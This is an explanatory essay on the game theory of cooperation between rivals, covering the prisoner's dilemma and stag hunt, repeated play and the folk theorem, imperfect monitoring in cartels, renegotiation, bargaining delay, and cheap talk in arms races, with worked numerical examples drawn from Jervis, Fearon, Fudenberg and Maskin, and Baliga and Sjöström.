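# When rivals can cooperate: repeated play, communication and third-party arbitration

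## Why rivals who would both gain from restraint may still not trust each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In one of its standard problems, two rivals must each choose whether to hold back or press ahead. They might be two states that could each build a new class of missile, two shops that could each undercut the other, or two companies that could each cut short a product's safety testing to sell it first. Both would do better if both held back than if both pressed ahead. Yet they often press ahead, and can do so even when both understand the situation.

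Political scientists know this problem best from relations between states, which have no government above them to enforce their promises. They call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler rather than disorder. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that anarchy can leave every state worse off than necessary, even when all of them want to preserve the status quo, because a policy that benefits a state if others reciprocate may be disastrous if they do not.

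### Two games with the same four numbers

Game theorists call holding back "cooperating" and pressing ahead "defecting". They give each player a number for each outcome, called a payoff, which is higher the more the player likes that outcome. In each cell of the two tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
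| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two prisoners separately and offer each leniency for informing on the other. If player B cooperates, player A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Each player earns 1, although both would prefer the 2 they would earn by cooperating.

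The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. A party of hunters will trap a stag if every man stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which he likes less. The numbers are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the 3 and the 2 exchanged, and the exchange alters the analysis completely. If B cooperates, A now does best to cooperate (3 against 2); if B defects, A does best to defect (1 against 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. (There is also a third, in which each player in effect tosses a coin.)

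Which outcome the hunters reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns A 3*p* on average and defecting earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives defection an advantage of exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so defecting is better however confident A is that B will cooperate.

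A stag hunter needs more confidence in the others when being deserted would leave him worse off. Jervis remarks that a man who will starve if he doesn't eat that day is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. If the payoff for cooperating alone in the example above falls from 0 to −3, A must think B at least 80 per cent likely to cooperate before doing the same. Voicing suspicion also increases it, because a hunter who wonders aloud whether the others are reliable gives them a reason to doubt him.

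To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt in practice, one has to know whether a player prefers mutual restraint to pressing ahead alone. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 that lacks this information. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, weighed three outcomes of building railways towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. Nicholson concluded in favour of building, but he never considered the case in which neither side built, so nobody can tell from his memorandum which game the British thought they were in.

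### Temptation, fear and blindness

Temptation, fear or blindness can keep rivals from restraining themselves. Temptation is the obstacle when a player does better by defecting even against a rival who is sure to cooperate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fear is the obstacle when defecting is better only if the rival also defects, as in the stag hunt. Blindness is the inability to tell whether the rival has defected. Neither table shows it, because each describes a single choice, but it matters once rivals can respond to what they see. The obstacles can also occur together. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has, in Jervis's words, "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect", because defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

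No single remedy works for all of these, as compensation shows. If a player who cooperates alone is guaranteed 1 instead of 0, then in the stag hunt cooperating earns 3 or 1 and defecting earns 2 or 1, so a player risks nothing by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 2 or 1 and defecting earns 3 or 1, so the guarantee removes the defensive motive for defecting but not the offensive one.

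Jervis discusses a real proposal of this kind, to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, because each feared being among the last out in a mass exodus. He calls their situation a many-person prisoner's dilemma, but it seems to be a stag hunt, since they were willing to stay if most others did. This is why insurance could be enough.

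Letting B see A's move before choosing also makes cooperation easier in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, B will answer cooperation with cooperation, so A, foreseeing this, cooperates and both earn 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, B will answer cooperation with defection, so A defects. Jervis applies this reasoning to states that could survive being cheated, which can wait and see and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was surrounded by sea and could let an aggressor show his intentions before responding, while Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on every side.

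Rivals who are tempted to defect will cooperate only if something changes what defection earns. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 1 on every defection would be enough, because defecting would then earn less than cooperating whether the other player cooperates (3 minus the fine, compared with 2) or defects (1 minus the fine, compared with 0). The loss of a rival's future cooperation can serve as the fine. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can use that threat to sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asked the contributors to a collection of studies to find simple routes to a mutually beneficial equilibrium, and simple strategies that restructure a situation to create one. The first task fits the stag hunt, where a good equilibrium already exists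 and players need a way to reach it, and the second fits a prisoner's dilemma played once, which has no such equilibrium.

Penalties cannot deter defection that nobody detects. If a rival notices only one defection in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 to deter a player who gains 1 by defecting. But heavy penalties are dangerous when the evidence is poor, because some will fall on players who kept the agreement. Rivals who cannot reliably observe each other need verification, which means checking a player's conduct with evidence that does not depend on its word. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, cites satellites as a new technology that let states monitor each other's arms and so made mutually beneficial treaties feasible. Monitoring deters defection only if the state doing it is able and willing to respond to what it finds.

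### What rivals know, say and observe

So far each player has known the other's payoffs, but real rivals seldom do. Game theorists call what a player privately knows about its own motives, costs or strength its type. Suppose A has the payoffs of a stag hunter, and B may be either another stag hunter or a greedy rival with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, who will defect whatever A does. If A thinks B is more likely than not to be greedy, A defects, and two stag hunters who would have cooperated had they known each other's type end up with 1 each. B also wonders about A's type and about what A suspects of B. In an arms race model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, such doubts can compound until even a small chance of meeting a greedy rival makes both sides arm.

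The ways states protect themselves make this distrust worse. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the situation in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. A state that arms out of fear may therefore buy the same ships as one that wants to expand.

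Rivals can try to overcome this distrust by talking. Their messages are called cheap talk if sending them doesn't affect the sender's payoff, nobody can verify them and they bind nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has reason to promise cooperation whether or not the promise is sincere, and will break it either way. In the stag hunt, a player has good reason to keep the promise once the rival believes it. The rival should still be a little wary, because a hunter who has already decided to chase the rabbit also does better if the others hunt the stag (a payoff of 2 instead of 1).

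Rivals can try to prove their motives through costly signals. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other this way in equilibrium if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This assumes that some rivals would cooperate if reassured. But analysts usually assume that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Slantchev observed in a review of Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In a single prisoner's dilemma, knowing more about the other side's motives would only confirm the case for defecting.

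Most rivals meet more than once. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 2 counts as 1.8 if it comes one period later and 1.62 if it comes two periods later. δ can also stand for the chance that the relationship continues. Rivals who always have a 90 per cent chance of meeting again can expect ten meetings in all.

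How rivals can use repeated meetings depends on monitoring, which means what each observes of the other's actions. Monitoring is perfect when players see everything, as when two petrol stations post their prices on opposite sides of a road. It is public when players share one noisy signal. For example, two fishing crews on a lake may both know how far the stock has fallen without knowing whether a hard winter or the other crew's fishing caused the decline. Monitoring is private when each player sees a different noisy signal, as when two wholesalers offer secret discounts and each must guess at the other's conduct from its own sales.

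### Four kinds of third party

Rivals who cannot cooperate on their own may bring in an outsider, and outsiders have different powers. A mediator listens to each player in confidence and recommends a solution but cannot enforce it. For example, a friend might listen to two quarrelling flatmates separately and then propose a cleaning rota, which either flatmate may ignore.

A delegated mediator acts for the players who sign up, following a published rule that depends on who has signed. For example, an agent might hold deposits from two neighbours who share a leaking roof. If both have signed, the agent pays the roofer. If only one has, the agent returns the money, so neither neighbour can end up paying for the whole roof by signing alone.

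An arbitrator gives a ruling that binds those who submitted the dispute. For example, a landlord and a tenant might agree beforehand to accept a surveyor's figure for how much of the deposit should cover a damaged floor. Carrying out the ruling takes an enforcer, someone who penalizes a player that breaks an agreement or ignores a ruling. A bailiff is one example, but the enforcer need not be an official, or even an outsider. Builders who refuse to work for a landlord known for not paying also penalize him.

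### Hobbes, Axelrod and Keohane

The question of whether cooperation requires an enforcer above the parties is much older than game theory. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that justice and mercy run against natural passions such as partiality, pride and revenge, so people will break faith when it suits them. Where no power is great enough to protect them, even those willing to keep faith will rely on their own strength, because they keep the laws of nature only when they can do so safely. An alliance against a common enemy provides only temporary cooperation, since it dissolves once the enemy has gone. Hobbes also argued that if a large number of people could act justly without a common power, all mankind could, and there would be no need for government. His solution was for everyone to confer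 their power on one man or one assembly.

He also considered the objection that bees and ants live together without a sovereign. He answered that among such creatures the private good and the common good coincide. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, called that condition harmony and agreed that it is rare in world politics. He distinguished it from cooperation, which arises where interests conflict and requires each party to adjust its policy to what the others want. Keohane was writing about the world economy at a time when the United States had lost some of the dominance, or hegemony, that had let it organise trade and finance after 1945. He argued that governments could still cooperate without a dominant state, and that international regimes would help them. By regimes he meant principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge. He conceded that hegemony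 often plays an important and even crucial part in creating regimes, but argued that they are easier to maintain than to create, and so can outlast the power that set them up.

Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, addressed Hobbes's problem more directly by asking under what conditions egoists without a central authority will come to cooperate. He modelled them as a population whose members meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, so that a player can answer one defection with another. Soldiers in opposing trenches on the Western Front in the First World War kept tacit truces in roughly this way, against the orders of their high commands.

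Axelrod and Keohane disagree with Hobbes less than it seems. Neither expects good intentions to suffice, and Keohane cites studies in which threats and punishments, combined with promises and rewards, secured more cooperation than persuasion alone. But while Hobbes thought a common power had to enforce cooperation, they hold that the parties' own ability to retaliate or withhold future benefits can be enough.

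Hobbes's case for a sovereign starts from the observation that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or in league with others. Jervis points out that states are much harder to kill than people, so a state can survive being cheated and then retaliate. The case for a sovereign is therefore weaker among large, resilient rivals than among rivals that a single betrayal could destroy.

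Fearon drew attention to bargaining, which neither camp had given much weight. Rivals have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always many possible versions, which they rank differently. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, whichever version they choose is easier to enforce. But each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer, and this may delay cooperation.

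### What theory, history and experiment can each show

Theorists can prove whether an equilibrium with restraint exists under stated conditions, but not that players will find it. They also can't tell from the mathematics which payoff table describes a given pair of rivals. Fearon thinks scholars argue so much over the right preferences partly because two-by-two games are poor models of what leaders face.

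Historians can show whether restraint held or broke down when the stakes were real. Motives are harder to recover, because conduct alone does not reveal whether a state was frightened or greedy. If it did, the state's rivals could have known at the time, and much of the fear would have disappeared. Historians therefore search the archives for what each side privately believed. Even with good archives, they cannot rerun a treaty without its inspectors to see whether it would have held.

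Experimenters can set the payoffs, decide what each player knows about the other, and change one condition at a time. Yoder and Haynes (2020) brought Kydd's model of the security dilemma into the laboratory to study when well-meaning players can build trust. A laboratory cannot reproduce the danger that real rivals face, because its players stand to lose only small sums of money and do not have to work out for themselves which game they are in.

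## Repeated play: when the threat of losing future cooperation is enough

When two players expect to meet again, a player considering defection must weigh one period's gain against the loss of the other's cooperation in many later periods. The simplest strategy that uses this threat is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever.

Suppose both players use it, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. A player who always cooperates earns 2 in every period, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, or 2/(1 − δ) in all. A player who defects earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

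2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If δ stands for the chance of meeting again, rivals who can expect two meetings in all, counting the present one, are just able to cooperate.

The threat is credible because, once each player expects the other to defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame-perfect if no player would gain by changing strategy alone after any history of play, including one in which somebody has cheated. This requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

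### Slow detection

The calculation assumes that a player sees a defection before the next period begins. If the player takes *k* periods to notice, the defector earns 3 in each of those periods and 1 in each period after. The discounted average payoff from defecting is then 3 − 2δᵏ per period, compared with 2 for cooperating, so cooperation requires δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

| Periods before the rival responds | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected number of meetings at that δ |
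|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | about 5 |
| 12 | 0.94 | about 18 |

Faster detection can therefore make up for impatience. Fearon derived the same condition for players who act continuously. If they discount the future at a rate *r* a year and take Δ years to detect a defection and respond to it, cooperation requires *r*Δ to be at most about 0.69 with the payoffs used here. Halving the lag thus helps as much as halving the discount rate. Rivals who discount at 10 per cent a year could tolerate a lag of nearly seven years. If a lone defector earned 5 instead of 3, they could tolerate a lag of less than three years.

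### The folk theorem

In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a much more general result. Sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the one-shot game would. They do this by threatening to go back to that one-shot equilibrium for ever if anybody deviates.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended this to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma the extension makes no difference, because the minimax payoff and the payoff from mutual defection are both 1. The extension matters when players can hurt each other more than they do in ordinary competition,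 as two firms can by flooding their market.

The punishments in their proof for two players are temporary. After a deviation, each player keeps the other's payoff low for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the original plan. Anyone who deviates during the punishment restarts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two periods of mutual defection are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Temporary punishment therefore requires players to be only slightly more patient than permanent punishment does.

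These results assume that players repeat the same game with no known end, that they see everything the others do, and that δ is close enough to 1. Even then, the folk theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, since a player who expects the other to defect in every period can do no better than defect too. Many lopsided arrangements are also equilibria. For example, sufficiently patient players could settle into a pattern in which A always cooperates and B defects 45 per cent of the time, which gives A an average of 1.1 and B 2.45. A accepts this because permanent defection would give A only 1. Rasmusen (1992) summarised the folk theorem as the statement that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of them over another.

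Even when repetition can sustain cooperation, each player needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. Suppose each chooses only between grim trigger and permanent defection. At a δ of 0.9, two grim-trigger players earn 20 each in total and two permanent defectors earn 10 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a permanent defector, the first earns 9 and the second 12. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Defecting no longer pays against a grim-trigger player, but a player may still defect for fear that the other will. A player should choose grim trigger if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/δ. That is one in nine when δ is 0.9, two in three when δ is 0.6, and certainty when δ is exactly 0.5. Rivals who barely satisfy the condition for cooperation are therefore unlikely to risk it.

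### A known last round

If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout.

Yet people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged and laboratory experiments confirm. One explanation, which several economists developed in the early 1980s, is that players are not quite sure what type of player they face. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the rival will always follow grim trigger. With *n* rounds left and no discounting, a player who defects now can expect to earn at most *n* + 2. A player who follows grim trigger earns 2*n* if the rival is of that type, and at least *n* − 1 otherwise. Cooperating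 is therefore at least as good as defecting when 299 or more rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, ordinary self-interested players could cooperate in more than 97 per cent of rounds.

This makes a distant deadline much less of a threat, but cooperation is still not the only possible result. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that changing the kind of irrationality players suspect in each other can support any of the folk theorem's outcomes. The explanation also requires many rounds, and it offers little help in a race that one side can win for good.

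### Punishing the innocent

Grim trigger is dangerous when players cannot be sure whether a rival has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, and demand varies unpredictably. When the price falls, a rival may have overproduced or customers may have bought less.

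The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all start a price war, returning to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, and then go back to limiting output. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more immediately but makes a price war slightly more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no firm overproduces.

Price wars still occur because demand sometimes falls far enough to trigger one. All the firms join in the punishment, even though each knows that the others have kept to the agreement, because each would have reason to start overproducing if low prices went unpunished.

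Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any week of restraint, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm would end cooperation permanently, after 40 weeks on average. The numbers are close to those Porter estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, although he and Green treated that case as suggestive rather than conclusive.

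Porter found that firms using a scheme of this kind profit most when they restrict output less than a monopolist would, because they then need fewer or shorter price wars to deter cheating. This work also implies that a sudden price war followed by a recovery may help hold a cartel together, whereas economists had usually taken it as a sign that the cartel was fragile.

Players can sometimes cooperate without such large losses even when the public signal is noisy. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proved that the folk theorem still holds, provided that the signal lets players distinguish statistically between one player's deviation and another's. They can then punish the likely culprit by shifting future gains to the others, instead of destroying gains for everyone. Green and Porter's firms cannot do this, because the price depends only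 on total output and so does not show which firm overproduced. Inspectors who can identify who probably cheated are therefore more useful than a measure that shows only that someone did. If each player has a private signal instead, the players may not agree that anyone has cheated, and they may have to talk before they can coordinate a response.

### More than two players

Members of larger groups also have more to gain from cheating. Suppose *n* shops share a town's customers equally at a high price. A shop that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the entire profit for one period, but the price war that follows leaves every shop with no profit. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two shops and 0.9 for ten.

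Players may also be less willing to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin described a game in which three players each choose one of two options, and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two could hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but they would also receive 0. Since all three always receive the same payoff, no one can reward the punishers without rewarding the culprit. As a result, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

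With three or more players, the folk theorem therefore also requires that their payoffs can vary independently. The others can then punish a deviator for long enough to cancel its gain, and afterwards receive a small bonus for punishing it. Rivals whose payoffs rise and fall together may be unable to do this.

### The temptation to forgive

Even two players may hesitate to carry out a punishment that hurts them both. Under grim trigger, both players earn 1 in every period after a defection, so the victim might prefer to forgive the cheat and go back to earning 2. But if the cheat expects to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters it.

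Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can talk after a defection are unlikely to carry out a plan if both prefer another that they think is available. They called a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leads to a continuation that both players like less than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this test because, after a defection, both players would prefer the continuation in which nobody has cheated.

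Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive if the players choose a different punishment, in which the cheat cooperates for one period while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The cheat gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in the next period, so the punishment deters cheating if δ is at least 1/2. The cheat will also accept the punishment if δ is at least 1/2, because refusing earns it 1 now but restarts the punishment. This threshold is the same as for grim trigger. The victim earns 3 during the punishment, so it has no reason to forgive early. In a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) credited Eric van Damme with this discovery and withdrew an earlier claim that cooperation would fail.

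Renegotiation is a greater constraint in most other games, including one in which two firms repeatedly choose their output, because it reduces the range of collusive outcomes that the players can sustain. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, found that patient players in almost any finite two-player game still have at least one efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The prisoner's dilemma calculation above does not depend on that proof.

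Making amends requires the players to agree on who cheated. In Green and Porter's cartel no firm has cheated, and every firm would gain by calling off the price war, so the objection to punishments that harm everyone is strongest there.

### When a long future delays agreement

Fearon used a model to show how a long future can lead rivals to hold out for better terms. Two states in the model must choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in, and then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce the deal.

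Each deal divides a benefit of 1 a year between them. State 1 receives *x* under the deal it prefers and *y* under the other, and state 2 receives the rest. While they hold out, they bear yearly costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂. In any equilibrium where they do not settle at once, the expected delay in years is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Fearon considered a case in which *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and each side's cost is 5. Measured against having no deal, the better deal is then worth 20 per cent more than the worse one. The expected delay is one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent, two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent. A patient state has more to gain from the better deal and also minds waiting less.

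The same formula suggests a partial answer to Fearon. A lower discount rate lengthens both the delay and the future that the states care about in the same proportion. In this example they lose one eleventh of the discounted gains from agreement whether the rate is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, so by their own valuation patient states are no worse at reaching agreement than impatient ones. The longer delay matters more to anyone whose losses the two states ignore.

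Fearon acknowledged that limiting the states to two possible deals was probably his most restrictive assumption. If they can also choose a compromise between the two and know each other's costs, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. Delay can return when each side's costs are private, because a state can hold out to prove that its costs are low. The less a state minds waiting, the longer it must hold out to be convincing. But some models with private information predict the opposite, so the theoretical question remains open. When several states negotiate, each is also under pressure to settle because the others may go ahead without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during the talks on the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty that set out to complete Europe's common market.

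The historical evidence is suggestive. Governments often agree quickly on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets, while disputes over borders and civil wars can last for decades. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. But Fearon could not measure discount rates directly and used the expected duration of an agreement instead. Larger stakes could also explain why disputes over borders and constitutions last longer than those over currency intervention, since his formula predicts longer delays when more depends on which deal the parties choose.

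Fearon's main case is the arms race of the 1950s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with the Soviet Union. Fearon thought they were holding out for better terms. In June 1955 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. This fits Fearon's model well, but the two sides also lacked reliable means of inspection, which could have prevented a treaty by itself. The talks that led to the SALT I arms agreements of 1972 are a cleaner test because satellites had made monitoring feasible by then. The hardest arguments in those talks were over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

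Even so, studies of negotiations are likely to overstate the obstacle posed by bargaining. States seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable, so cases in which enforcement was the barrier may leave no negotiations to study. Fearon made this point himself, and it limits what his examples can show about the relative importance of bargaining and enforcement.

A long future can also encourage fighting when the balance of power is changing. Tingley analysed bargaining in which one side expects to become stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The other side has more reason to fight now if it values the future more or thinks the relationship is more likely to continue.

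## Talking before acting: when unenforced promises calm mutual fear

The threat of losing future cooperation does not help rivals who face a single decisive choice, such as whether to start a weapons programme that neither could easily reverse. In a stag hunt they don't need the threat, because each prefers to hold back if the other does, but each needs a reason to believe that the other will. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that fear can make such rivals arm even when nearly all of them are peaceful, and that cheap talk, or non-binding messages, can sometimes prevent this.

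### How a few aggressors can make everyone arm

Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. A state that builds pays a cost *c*, and gains µ if the other does not build. A state that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. State A's payoffs are as follows.

| | B arms | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | −*c* | µ − *c* |
| A holds back | −*d* | 0 |

Each state's *c* is its type, which its rival does not know. It can include political and moral costs as well as financial ones, so a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a low *c*. Both states know *d*, µ and how likely each level of cost is. Every possible cost is below *d*, so any state would rather arm than be unarmed against an armed rival. A state whose cost is above µ has the preferences of a stag hunter. One whose cost is below µ is a determined aggressor, which arms whatever its rival does.

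If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, arming earns it (1 − *p*)µ − *c* on average and holding back earns −*pd*. It therefore arms if its cost is no more than

(1 − *p*)µ + *pd*.

Suppose that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that *d* is 1.2 and that µ is 0.05. Determined aggressors then make up 5 per cent of possible rivals. If only they armed, *p* would be 0.05, and any state with a cost below 0.1075 would want to arm in self-defence. That raises the chance of meeting an armed rival to 10.75 per cent, so states with costs up to 0.174 arm too. Each step follows the rule *p*′ = 0.05 + 1.15*p*. Counting the aggressors as the first step, the share that arms reaches 25 per cent at the fourth step, 55 per cent at the seventh and 100 per cent by the tenth.

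Each state reasons through these steps before either has built anything. Both are certain to arm, although there is a 90 per cent chance that both are stag hunters who would have preferred mutual restraint. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described the same spiral using an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Each might shoot only because he thinks the other expects him to.

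Baliga and Sjöström identified the condition that makes the spiral complete. Let F(*c*) be the share of types whose cost is at most *c*. Their multiplier condition is

F(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*.

If every type with a cost below *c* arms, a state that holds back can expect to lose F(*c*)*d*. Under the multiplier condition, this loss is at least *c*, so a state with cost *c* arms too and the spiral continues. Universal arming is then the only equilibrium for any µ above zero. In the example, the condition holds because the expected loss, 1.2*c*, is never less than *c*.

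The condition fails when low costs are rare enough. Suppose the share of types with costs up to *c* is *c*² instead of *c*. Even if µ rises to 0.22 to keep the share of determined aggressors at 5 per cent, the spiral stops once about 11 per cent of types arm. States with higher costs are unlikely enough to meet an armed rival that they can risk not arming. Universal arming remains an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

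The spiral also requires intermediate types, through whom fear spreads from the aggressors to the peaceful. If every rival were either greedy or an identical stag hunter who needed to be only half sure that the other side would cooperate, a 5 per cent chance of greed would not deter the stag hunters from cooperating.

### Why peaceful states cannot simply say so

Now each state can send one of two free messages, Dove or Hawk, before it decides whether to arm. If states with high costs said Dove and those with low costs said Hawk, an aggressor would say Dove as well, because it wants its rival unarmed and a state that hears Hawk has reason to arm in self-defence.

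Baliga and Sjöström proved that no dividing line between the two messages solves this problem when the multiplier condition holds. Aggressors will say Hawk only if the rival is at least as likely to hold back after hearing Hawk as after hearing Dove. States that say Dove must therefore sometimes hold back after hearing Hawk, which makes sense only if some states that say Hawk also hold back. But then a state exactly on the dividing line, which should find the two messages equally good, strictly prefers one of them. The only consistent outcome is that every state arms regardless of the messages sent.

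### Why the middle group says Hawk

In the equilibrium that works, states fall into three groups, and the most and least aggressive states send the same message. With the numbers above, the groups are as follows.

| Group | Cost of arming | Share of types | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 0.21 | 21% | Dove | arms |
| Fairly tough | 0.21 to 0.36 | 15% | Hawk | holds back if the other also says Hawk, otherwise arms |
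| Normal | above 0.36 | 64% | Dove | holds back if the other also says Dove, otherwise arms |

Saying Dove gives a state the best chance of an unarmed rival, but leaves it unsure whether a rival that also says Dove is normal or very tough. Saying Hawk makes the rival more likely to arm, but the state then knows what the rival will do, because neither arms if both say Hawk and both arm if only one does. Very tough states arm anyway and care only about finding the rival unarmed, so they say Dove. Normal states also say Dove, because they dislike arming so much that they would rather risk facing a very tough rival. Fairly tough states have the strongest interest in matching what the rival does, so they say Hawk and accept a higher chance that the rival arms in order to know what it will do.

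The expected payoffs of three states, one from each group, show why none of them wants to change its strategy.

| Cost of arming | Say Dove, then arm | Say Dove, trust another Dove | Say Hawk | Payoff without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.8 | −0.77 | −0.37 | −0.68 | −0.80 |

The best strategy is different in each row, and all three states do better than they would without talk.

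The boundaries between the groups, *c*_L and *c*_H, come from two equations. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, they are

(*c*_H − *c*_L)*c*_L = (1 − *c*_H)µ

[1 − 2(*c*_H − *c*_L)]*c*_H = *c*_L*d*.

In the first, a state at the lower boundary is indifferent between saying Hawk and falsely saying Dove. Saying Hawk avoids the cost of arming if its rival is fairly tough (the left side), while saying Dove gains it µ if its rival is normal (the right side). In the second, a state at the upper boundary is indifferent between saying Hawk and sincerely saying Dove. As a Dove it arms less often, but it loses *d* if its rival is very tough.

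The messages stop the spiral because the states that would have spread it say Hawk. After two states have said Dove, each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is very tough. That risk would lead a state with a cost of 0.3 to arm, which would frighten states with slightly higher costs. But a state with a cost of 0.3 has said Hawk. The remaining peaceful states all have costs above 0.36, so for them the risk of not arming is worth taking.

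Both states now hold back in 43 per cent of encounters, compared with none before. Both arm in 30 per cent, and only one arms in the other 27 per cent. Talk works better when aggressors are rarer. Mutual restraint rises to 63 per cent when aggressors make up 1 per cent of types (µ = 0.01), and to 85 per cent when they make up 0.1 per cent (µ = 0.001). Baliga and Sjöström proved that it approaches certainty as µ approaches zero.

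### Deception and other limits

When only one state arms, the other is a normal state that trusted a rival that falsely presented itself as a Dove. An aggressor will not identify itself if doing so would make its rival arm, so any cheap-talk equilibrium that allows restraint must sometimes leave a peaceful state exposed. Normal states accept this risk because without talk they would certainly be in an arms race.

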